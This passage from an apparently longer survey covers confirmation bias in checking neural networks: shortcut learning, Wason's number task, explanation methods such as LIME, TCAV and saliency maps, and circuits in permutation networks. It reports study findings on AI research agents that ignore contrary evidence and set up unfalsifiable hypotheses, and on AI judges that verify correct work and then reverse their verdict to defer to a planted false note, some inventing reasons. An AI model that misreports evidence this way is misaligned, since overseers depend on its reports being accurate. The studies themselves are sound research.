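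### Cows on grass and cows on beaches

This reasoning is about sets, so it applies to a network as well as to a number puzzle. Wason's experiment doesn't show whether people who study networks behave like his students. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) apply findings on twenty cognitive biases to people who read rules that a program has extracted from data, and they discuss positive testing. They say that experiments on machine learning itself still need to be done. More direct evidence comes from work such as a blinded user study of explanation methods and trials of AI agents that audit models.

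Suppose an investigator believes that a network labels pictures "cow" when they contain a cow. The investigator wants to describe the set of pictures that get this label. A positive test uses a picture with a cow, and a negative test uses one without. The next table compares four rules the network might have learned.

| What the network needs to see | Cow in a meadow | Cow on a beach | Empty meadow |
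|---|---|---|---|
| A cow | "cow" | "cow" | Another label |
| Grass | "cow" | Another label | "cow" |
| A cow and grass | "cow" | Another label | Another label |
| A cow or grass | "cow" | "cow" | "cow" |

A cow in a meadow gets the same answer under all four rules. The cow on the beach is also a positive test, but it refutes the investigator's hypothesis if the network relies on grass alone or needs both cues. So positive testing in itself is not the reason someone misses the grass shortcut.

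Taking the test pictures from the same source as the training pictures makes a shortcut hard to detect. If 98% of the cows in that source stand on grass, a random picture of a cow has only a 2% chance of exposing a network that detects grass. Ten such pictures have an 18% chance of including even one cow away from grass. Within this source the grass rule is in effect broader than the cow rule, as in Wason's task, so the investigator gets one success after another. The two rules only overlap across all possible pictures, however, and pictures of cows on a beach would show that the network had not learned the cow rule.

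If either cue is enough, however, no picture of a cow will reveal the mistake. The investigator then needs a negative test, and a random one is unlikely to help, since most pictures without cows have no grass either. Geirhos and colleagues describe a negative test that worked, in which a network labelled a lush, hilly landscape with no animals "herd of grazing sheep". They also mention that networks confidently apply the label "guitar" to certain abstract patterns and to pictures that look to people like noise, aeroplanes or food. Testing only with photographs of guitars would not reveal this.

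An easier way to find such cases is to check whether each picture the network has already labelled "cow" contains one. Klayman and Ha treat this as another form of positive testing, because it starts from known members of the category. They show that, when the category is rare, this method is more likely to find members that the hypothesis misses than a search among the cases that the hypothesis excludes. It still depends on the collection, because the network cannot mislabel an empty meadow if there are no pictures of one.

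The empty meadow is a negative test of the hypothesis "cow" but a positive test of the hypothesis "grass", so someone who already suspects grass will think of it at once. A variant of Wason's task, which Klayman and Ha describe, suggests how much a second hypothesis can help. In 1980 Tweney and colleagues told people that every set of three numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED". Increasing numbers were DAX and everything else was MED, so the task was logically the same as Wason's. People used even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they were much more successful, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules to find and ran positive tests of each.

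Unlike Wason, networks also make mistakes. He always answered correctly, so a single "no" was enough to refute a rule. If a network normally recognises 95% of cows, one missed cow on a beach is little evidence that the beach caused the error. Missing four out of five would be hard to attribute to chance, since a network that missed cows at random 5% of the time would do this in only about one of every 33,000 sets of five. Even then, the cause might be some other difference between beaches and pastures, such as the light or the distance to the animal.

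### The case for starting with the intended rule

The intended rule is often a reasonable first guess. The designers chose the examples and labels so that this rule would get them right, and training favours rules that do, whereas most shortcuts fail on some of the examples. The intended rule is also practical to start with because people can usually say roughly what it predicts for a new picture. An investigator would need some reason to suspect a rule about patches of grey in the corner of an X-ray before starting with that instead.

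But the intended rule can be more likely than any single shortcut without being more likely than all of them together. If it is twenty times as plausible as any one shortcut, and there are twenty such shortcuts, the chance that the network learned the intended rule is one half. People easily miss this because they compare the intended rule with the one or two shortcuts they can think of.

The argument from training gives no reason to expect that a network learned the intended rule when a shortcut fits the examples just as well, or fits them better, as the surgical ink did in the skin-cancer pictures. The argument is strongest when the data are large and varied and every likely shortcut often fails on them. It is weakest when the data come from a few hospitals or a single camera.

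The defence also assumes that later tests will correct a wrong starting hypothesis, but tests on pictures from the same source as the training data may not. Geirhos and colleagues would instead start with a version of Morgan's Canon, a maxim from animal psychology that favours the simpler explanation of a behaviour. This does not remove the problem, because an investigator who suspects that a network recognises cows by the grass, and tests it only on cows in meadows, will find the suspicion confirmed every time. It is probably better to start by assuming that the network learned the intended rule, then try hard to disprove it.

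### Language models as investigators

AI systems now do a growing share of research, so it matters whether they test hypotheses any better than people do. In the following studies, models guessed number rules, carried out scientific projects or graded the work of other AI systems. None of them interpreted networks, so any conclusion about how they would study one is an inference.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Wason's task. A model saw three numbers and then had 45 turns. On each turn it stated its current guess at the rule and tried a new set of numbers. The starting numbers always fitted at least four different rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, include both positive and negative numbers, and contain a multiple of three. Each model played 80 games under each set of instructions.

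The researchers also tried two sets of instructions adapted from experiments on people. Under "Think-in-Opposites", the model had to pick a property of the last set it had tried and construct a set with the opposite property. Under "Dual-Goal", it had to find a rule for each of two labels, DAX and MED. The table shows how often the models found the rule. The last column gives the ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests under the ordinary instructions.

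| Model | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With written reasoning before each answer* | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.15 |
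| *Without written reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 36% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 29% | 13% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 38% | 20% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 6% | 8% | 0.35 |

Every ratio is below one, so all the models mostly tried sets that fitted their current guess. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the special instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but this average covers only the six runs with written reasoning. In the runs without written reasoning, the average rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. The eleven "models" include only eight different ones, because the three Qwen3 models were run both with and without written reasoning.

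All eight models are now old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful, dates from 2025. In the end, 21 of Wason's 29 students found his rule, a rate close to Gemini's, but they were tested on only one rule.

Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but a higher ratio is evidently not the only way to do better. When Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point and say that the hidden rules in their experiment are generally broad. The experiment therefore measures how much positive testing reduces success in conditions where the reduction is likely to be large.

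The improvement partly carried over to other tasks. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on answers the models had given under the Think-in-Opposites instructions. Both then did better at working out which objects set off a machine, though not as well as when given instructions written for that task. The smaller model also solved 60% of a set of competition mathematics problems within five retries, up from 33%. The larger model's gains in mathematics were too small to distinguish from chance.

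Someone studying a cow classifier might apply Think-in-Opposites by starting with a photograph of a cow on grass and looking for one of a cow on something else. But the photograph also has a sky, a season, a camera angle and a photographer's style, and the instruction doesn't specify which property to change.

Newer models have related problems when they carry out whole research projects. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and software, with models such as Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 100 tasks taken mostly from published science. An AI judge searched the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. In 44.6% of runs, it found a hypothesis that the experiment could hardly have disproved. For example, one agent tried to show that combining three technologies was an emerging field. It said it would give up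 this claim only if more than half of the papers it had collected already combined them, but by its own count about 0.67% did.

In 60.8% of runs, the judge found that the AI researcher had noticed contrary evidence and ignored it in its conclusions. Another failure is staying with one narrow set of hypotheses, which Fei and colleagues call frame-lock. In a project on batteries, an AI researcher found that its prediction was wrong but explained the result with a variation on the same idea, although it had read about the better method at the start. Fei and colleagues treat their labels for this kind of failure as less certain than their other labels.

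They also point out why frame-lock is hard to correct from outside. If an AI researcher writes down a flaw and ignores it, another program can find the note and reject the report, but there is nothing to find if the researcher never considered a second hypothesis. The same would apply to a study of a network. A reviewer reading a log of careful experiments on cows would find no hint about grass and would have to think of it independently.

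### Judges who hear the verdict first

The judge may also start with an expectation, because the people who set it up often pass on an earlier opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such an opinion affects AI judges that decide whether another AI system has completed a task. The judges could open files, query databases and run code, and separate programs determined the correct verdicts. The researchers first let each judge work normally, then added a sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

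| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts that the false note reversed | Range across five sets of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 36–48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 6–48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 12–77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 3–27% |

The most accurate judge was also the one the note misled most often. In one case a judge checked a database and confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived correctly, then failed the work because the expert had supposedly found that it did not succeed. Brown and colleagues used other models to classify the reversals. In about 75% of those by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. The two smaller judges more often stopped looking too early or invented a reason.

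The students in Wason's experiment chose uninformative tests of their own ideas, whereas these judges often ran the right test but gave somebody else's opinion more weight than the result. Better tests would help the students but might do little for the judges. For both Claude judges, longer investigations were associated with slightly more reversals, though this may be because difficult cases take longer and are easier to get wrong.

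A false note saying the work had failed usually did more damage than one saying it had succeeded. Favourable notes reversed between 5% and 36% of correct verdicts, depending on the set of tasks. The belief that a network has learned the intended rule is a favourable expectation, so these lower figures are probably the closer comparison. Weaker notes also had less effect. A note whose supposed writer admitted to only skimming the work reversed an average of 11% of correct verdicts across judges and sets of tasks, compared with 31% for a note attributed to the confident expert.

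One added line telling the judge to distrust earlier opinions reduced Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, averaged over the sets of tasks. But the notes had sometimes led the judge to correct a mistaken verdict, and these corrections also fell, from 30% to 12%. Across all four judges, about a third of the corrections came from a useful check that the judge had skipped the first time, so an expectation can also improve an investigation.

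In a related experiment, the wording of a note made a large difference. Sonnet had a list of possible faults and marked the ones it found in a piece of work. When told in a note that the faults were present, it marked 46% to 65% of those it had previously left unmarked. When asked to check for the same faults, it marked only 22% to 24%. If the same holds for audits of networks, it would be safer to ask an AI auditor whether a pneumonia detector uses the lungs than to tell it that the detector does.

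## Explanation methods that need the suspected cue supplied

An investigator who can't think of a rival hypothesis may hope that an explanation method will suggest one. These methods take a trained network and produce something a person can inspect, such as a copy of a picture with the important parts highlighted. If the network recognises cows by the grass, the method should highlight the grass, even if the investigator never thought of it. The best-known demonstration seemed to work this way, but in later experiments, people who didn't know what to look for failed to clearly reject faulty networks.

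### The husky in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* It hides parts of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to estimate how much each part mattered. To test it on people, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

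Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background.

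The explanations probably helped, but the conditions were favourable. The snow was easy to see, and both mistakes pointed to it, which is presumably why nearly half of the students had already thought of it. No group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the 13 extra mentions may have come from looking again. The students also judged only a bad classifier, and they might have become just as suspicious of a good one if its explanations had included a little snow.

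Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence that explanations can expose a cue nobody has named. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One relied heavily on features such as headers and authors' names, and scored 94.0% on posts from the same source but only 57.3% on web pages about religion. The other, trained after people had removed many of these features, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. People recruited online saw the words that mattered most to each classifier in a few posts, and were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages. They had an advantage over most investigators, though, because they could compare the bad classifier with a better one, and the cues were words, which anyone can read.

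The wolf in the snow has since become a stock example, and researchers sometimes describe it to the people they are testing. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked users to find irrelevant concepts that image classifiers relied on. The instructions included the wolf example and a note that one classifier's list of concepts contained some potentially spurious candidates. These hints are reasonable in a study of how to repair classifiers, but the study cannot show what users would have found without them.

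### What the user has to put in

LIME belongs to the first of three common families of explanation method. All three require the user to make some choice, which often depends on what the user already suspects.

| Method | What the user supplies | What comes out | Where the user's guess enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A picture and a category | A map of the pixels that mattered | Choosing a picture that contains the cue, and interpreting the highlighted area |
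| TCAV | Example pictures of a concept, and a category | A score for that concept | Choosing the concept |
| Influence ranking | A test picture | Training pictures in order of influence | Choosing a test picture that contains the cue, and noticing what the top pictures share |

A *saliency map* estimates how much each pixel mattered to the network's score for a category. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes. SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of the picture, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank picture to the real one. If a network relies on a hospital tag, a map of a scan without the tag cannot highlight it. If a map highlights a cow's head, the user still has to decide whether the shape of the head or the texture of its coat mattered. Some cues also have no single location, like the traces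 of the hospital throughout the pneumonia scans.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. A user can apply it to test, for example, whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras.

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures of a concept were enough in one of their tests.
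2. Run both sets through the network and record the numbers that one of its layers produces, called activations. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, *v*, stands for "striped".
3. For each zebra picture *x*, calculate *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*, where *f*(*x*) is the layer's activations and *h* is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of them. If *S*(*x*) is positive, a small step towards "striped" would raise the score.
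4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S*(*x*) is positive.
5. Repeat this many times, typically 500, with new random pictures, and discard the concept unless its score differs consistently from 0.5.

TCAV lets users test any concept they like, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues present as an advantage, but users have to think of the concept first. The researchers found that a widely used network associated aprons with women, and counted this among results that "confirmed our suspicion". TCAV can still show something unexpected about a concept that users chose to test. A network for grading diabetic eye disease gave weight to a type of aneurysm when identifying mild cases, although doctors associate it with more serious ones. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it tended to grade mild cases as moderate. The researchers tested for aneurysms because doctors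 use them in diagnosis. Nobody would have tested for a peculiarity of the camera without already suspecting it.

An *influence ranking* orders the training pictures by roughly how much the loss on a particular test picture would change if each were given more weight in training. The usual formula is −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train), where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one picture with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the test picture is an X-ray with a hospital tag, and all the top-ranked pictures have tags too, an attentive user may notice the pattern.

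Knowing the possible cues may not be enough to interpret a saliency map. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without words to see which cue each one relied on. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture, even the one trained with words that were always right. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people then looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the word were. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

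### Planted tags, stripes and blurs

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whether these methods reveal unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. They test whether she could use explanation methods to discover that something is wrong.

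To find out, they gave networks a *planted rule*, an unintended rule that researchers introduce on purpose so that they know what an investigation should find. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set they added a cue to the training pictures of one category, such as the hands of children before puberty. The cue was a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

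Adding a cue to the training data doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, as the cabs showed, so Adebayo and colleagues tested whether each network did by computing a *spurious score*. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the network had not assigned to the chosen category, then added the cue. The score is the share of these pictures that the network then moved into that category. They counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and category.

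They then compared explanations from faulty and normal networks using three measures. The first, for a known cue, compares the faulty network's map of a picture containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. High similarity is good here. The second, the "cause-for-concern" measure, is for an unknown cue. It compares the two networks' maps of pictures without the cue, and high similarity means that nothing would alert an engineer to the fault. The third, a false-alarm measure, compares the two networks' maps of pictures with the cue. If these are very similar, an engineer might wrongly conclude that the normal network relies on the cue. A variant of this measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

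The table gives results for hand X-rays, on a scale where identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient method that keeps only positive values at each step of the calculation.

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
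|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal network against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was present and the network relied on it, but none did much to reveal the blur. Perhaps more worrying, the plain gradient method also highlighted the tag for a normal network that ignored it. That network's maps scored 0.56 against the ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.65 for the faulty network's. For dog breeds, the normal network's maps scored higher than the faulty network's, at 0.76 to 0.71. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies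 on it.

The figures for an unknown cue are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not have revealed the tag, yet by their own measure, three of the four methods produced maps for the faulty network that were only weakly similar to a normal network's. But an engineer with only the faulty network couldn't know that a normal one would have produced different maps. Two normal networks might also produce rather different maps, so the scores would be easier to interpret alongside scores for such a pair.

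TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. It didn't reliably detect the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only concepts a radiologist would consider, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the faulty and normal networks. The engineer in their example would have got reassuring results about the anatomy and wouldn't have found out about the tag.

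When a test picture contained the cue, influence rankings placed more training pictures with the cue near the top. But scores on a common quality check for these rankings also rose. The check measures how many of the top-ranked pictures belong to the same category as the test picture, on the theory that a sound network should learn about wrists from other wrists of the same age. Because the cue appeared in only one category, relying on it made the faulty network look better.

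### Users with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They randomly assigned people to a group that was warned about possible misleading cues or a "blinded" group that was not. People then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings. People in the control condition saw only the classifier's predictions.

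| Explanation | Normal network, blinded | Normal network, warned | Faulty network, blinded | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only users who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. Users who were not warned did not conclusively reject it with any method.

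The explanations made blinded users somewhat more cautious. Their median rating for the faulty network was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without one, and Adebayo and colleagues report all three lower ratings as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influence rankings also gave the normal network a 3. A warning alone was no better, since warned users without explanations rated the faulty network above the normal one. People apparently needed both to know what kind of cue to look for and to have a tool that could test for it directly.

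These medians come from a single task, so the differences between individual methods may not hold elsewhere. But the general result fits how the tools work. Users who have been warned about a cue can test that concept with TCAV and get a number for it, whereas they still have to interpret a saliency map.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Explanations can even hinder the person checking a network. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with a total of 950 people recruited online. The studies compared two methods that produce heatmaps, GradCAM and BagNet, with two that match parts of a picture to similar parts of training pictures, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. In one task, people saw a single prediction of a bird's species with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four different predictions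 and had to pick the right one. The researchers hid the species names so that people would have to use the explanations.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct choice among four, network right | Correct choice among four, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
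| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. When the network was wrong, those who saw GradCAM's heatmaps picked the right species about as often as they would have by guessing (25%). This may be confirmation bias, as Kim, Meister and colleagues call it, but they had no group without explanations, so they can't tell how much of the belief the explanations caused. Their tasks also concern whether an answer is right, so they don't test whether people notice when a network gives right answers for bad reasons, as networks that use shortcuts often do.

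In a version with everyday photographs, telling people the true category made them slightly worse at picking the right prediction. The researchers suggest that people who knew what the object was may have preferred heatmaps that covered it neatly. If so, they were judging each explanation by how well it matched their idea of the task.

Recent studies of other kinds of explanation have found similar problems. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who found a language model's written reasoning helpful tended to believe its answer. The more convincing the explanation was, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. One format avoided this problem, and users found it helpful 72.4% of the time. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that people rated their understanding and trust higher when visual explanations came with text written by a language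 model. Higher trust is a benefit only if it is warranted, which ratings alone cannot show.

In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants used a dashboard that showed several explanations of the same model. One participant misread a chart, then took another chart as evidence for the misreading because the two seemed to agree, although they provided different kinds of information. Another participant couldn't understand one of the charts and relied entirely on a second, drawing conclusions it did not support. Adding more explanations may therefore do little to help people who use them to confirm what they already think.

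Some results are more encouraging. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about documents and marks the evidence for its answer. People reliably distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, and could often work out the correct answer from the marked evidence alone. The task probably helps, because a person can read and check the marked part of a document, which isn't possible with a red patch on a bird's wing. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that the design of explanations also matters. People understood biased models considerably better when the display stated explicitly how much each feature mattered and in which direction. They also perceived slightly more bias and trusted the models slightly less.

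### Information that people do not extract

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues that explanations contain a good deal of information about unknown cues, even if people don't see it. They first criticised the earlier measures, using a toy problem with simple shapes to compare ideal heatmaps with random noise. On the measure for a known cue, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965, and on the other two measures their scores were practically identical. A high similarity score may therefore be very weak evidence that an explanation is good. This criticism seems justified, but it doesn't affect the study of 200 users, which did not depend on those measures.

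Their alternative replaces the human user with a second classifier, trained to predict from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a normal network. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks, then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on the other 30 of each. The divergence score is the classifier's test accuracy, and guessing gives 50%.

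| Pictures and cue | Saliency maps | Influence rankings | Concept method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square in the corner | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, square in the corner | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

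The classifier did better than chance with all three types of explanation. It even succeeded with pictures without the cue, from categories unrelated to it. With saliency maps of such pictures of 3D shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that would tell a person which network was faulty.

This is good evidence that planting a cue subtly changes a network's explanations throughout, but weaker evidence that anyone could use those changes to find an unsuspected cue. The classifier learned from 70 networks with the same planted cue, so the training examples in effect supplied the cue, and anyone who could build such a collection would already know it. A harder test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, and check whether it recognises one that relies on noise.

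The two papers are therefore compatible. Cardozo and colleagues show that the explanations differ, while Adebayo and colleagues show that people who don't suspect the right cue make poor use of the difference. The engineer with the knee X-rays would still need a way to tell which differences matter.

### Newer tools and the source of the guess

The newer papers mostly offer new tools and do not repeat the comparison between warned and blinded users. Some of these tools require a less specific guess about the cue than the older ones did.

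Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, address cues that people can't see. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't point to the features that reveal it. The method uses three networks: the one under investigation, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to recognise sex. It ranks image regions by their importance to each network and compares the rankings. If the first network's ranking matches the sex detector's more closely than the balanced network's does, the first network is probably using sex as a shortcut. In tests on photographs of celebrities, chest X-rays and brain scans, the results reflected how closely the attribute and the label were correlated in the training data. The user no longer has to recognise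 the cue in a heatmap, but still has to suspect sex and have it recorded for every image.

An investigator can also start from a misclassified picture. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square on training pictures of sheep but not of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. For one such picture, GradCAM mainly highlighted the sheep, since there was no square to highlight. Ranking the training pictures by their influence on the prediction brought up sheep with squares, and a saliency map of this influence showed that it came from the squares.

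This weakens one of Adebayo and colleagues' conclusions, that the user of an influence ranking needs a test picture with the cue in it. Bacha and George needed only a picture the network had misclassified, and they had plenty because they had left the squares out of the test pictures. If the test pictures had come from the same distribution as the training pictures, the sheep would have had squares too, and the network would probably have classified them correctly. An investigator would then have had few mistakes to start from and no particular reason to ask about the sheep.

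Other tools propose the cues automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read training texts without their labels and suggest surface patterns that a text classifier might exploit. Each suggestion comes with short code that checks whether a text has the pattern, so that later steps can test it. For sound recordings, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) cuts out the segments that best explain a classifier's decisions. Models describe these segments in words, and a language model lists the recurring descriptions. In one case, the list revealed that a classifier was using laughter to detect applause. An older approach groups saliency maps from many pictures to look for unusual strategies, though Delzer and Bender found that the standard tool for this handles complex features and very rare groups poorly.

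Users of these tools no longer have to come up with the cue, but they do have to recognise it as a shortcut. That is easy with laughter and applause, but would be harder with a list of image features from a pneumonia detector. An investigator who expects the network to have learned about lungs may find a medical reason for almost anything on the list.

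## Expected algorithms read into network weights

Investigators can also study a network's weights directly instead of using highlighted pictures. This kind of reverse engineering is called mechanistic interpretability. It usually produces a *circuit*, a set of parts inside the network that, according to the researchers, carry out a particular computation together.

In the cases below, the network's answers are mostly right, so the dispute is about how it computes them. The investigator may expect the network to follow the steps a mathematician or a schoolteacher would use. The best-documented example concerns small networks that multiply permutations. Two teams studied the same setup and described different algorithms, and a third then found structure that both had missed.

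### Shuffling cards

A *permutation* is a way of rearranging things in a row, such as five cards. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one and then the other, which gives another permutation. Five cards have 120 permutations, which together form the group S₅. The network receives two of them and has to identify their product, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Three cards, starting in the order ABC, are enough to explain the other terms. Two of the six permutations, doing nothing and swapping A and B, leave C where it is. Combining these two never moves C, so they form a *subgroup*, a collection that you cannot leave by combining its members. We can now sort all six permutations by where they send the card from place 3.

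| Where the card from place 3 goes | Resulting orders |
|---|---|
| Place 3 | ABC, BAC |
| Place 2 | ACB, BCA |
| Place 1 | CAB, CBA |

Each row is a *coset* of that subgroup. Sorting the permutations by which card ends up in place 3 gives a second set of cosets.

Cosets are useful because partial information about each permutation can answer a question about their product. For example, to tell whether the card in place 5 of a five-card deck ends up in place 1 after two shuffles, you only need to know where the first shuffle sends that card and which place the second shuffle moves to place 1. If the two places are the same, the answer is yes.

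### Matrices or cosets

Mathematicians often study permutations using matrices, which are grids of numbers. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their product. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks use the following algorithm.

1. Look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) for the two inputs.
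2. Multiply them to get ρ(*ab*), the matrix of the product.
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply ρ(*ab*) by the matrix of the reverse of *c* and take the trace, which is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The trace is largest when *c* is the right answer, because *ab* and the reverse of *c* then cancel out.

The researchers found two representations in the network they studied most closely. The "sign" representation is +1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The "standard" representation uses four-by-four matrices. The algorithm extended one that Nanda and others had already found in networks that add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112.

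The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to one that depends on the right, then applies ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. A final set of weights converts the results into a score for each of the 120 answers.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design. The numbers going into one neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup with 20 members. They then compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups of S₅, and did the same for networks trained on six cards. For each neuron and subgroup, they divided the variance within cosets, summed over the cosets, by the overall variance. For over 99.2% of neurons, this ratio was below 1 for some subgroup, and for most of those neurons it was below one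 millionth.

Their example of such a neuron checks whether the product sends the card from place 5 to place 1.

| Place | Number added if the first shuffle sends the card from place 5 here | Number added if the second shuffle fills place 1 from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

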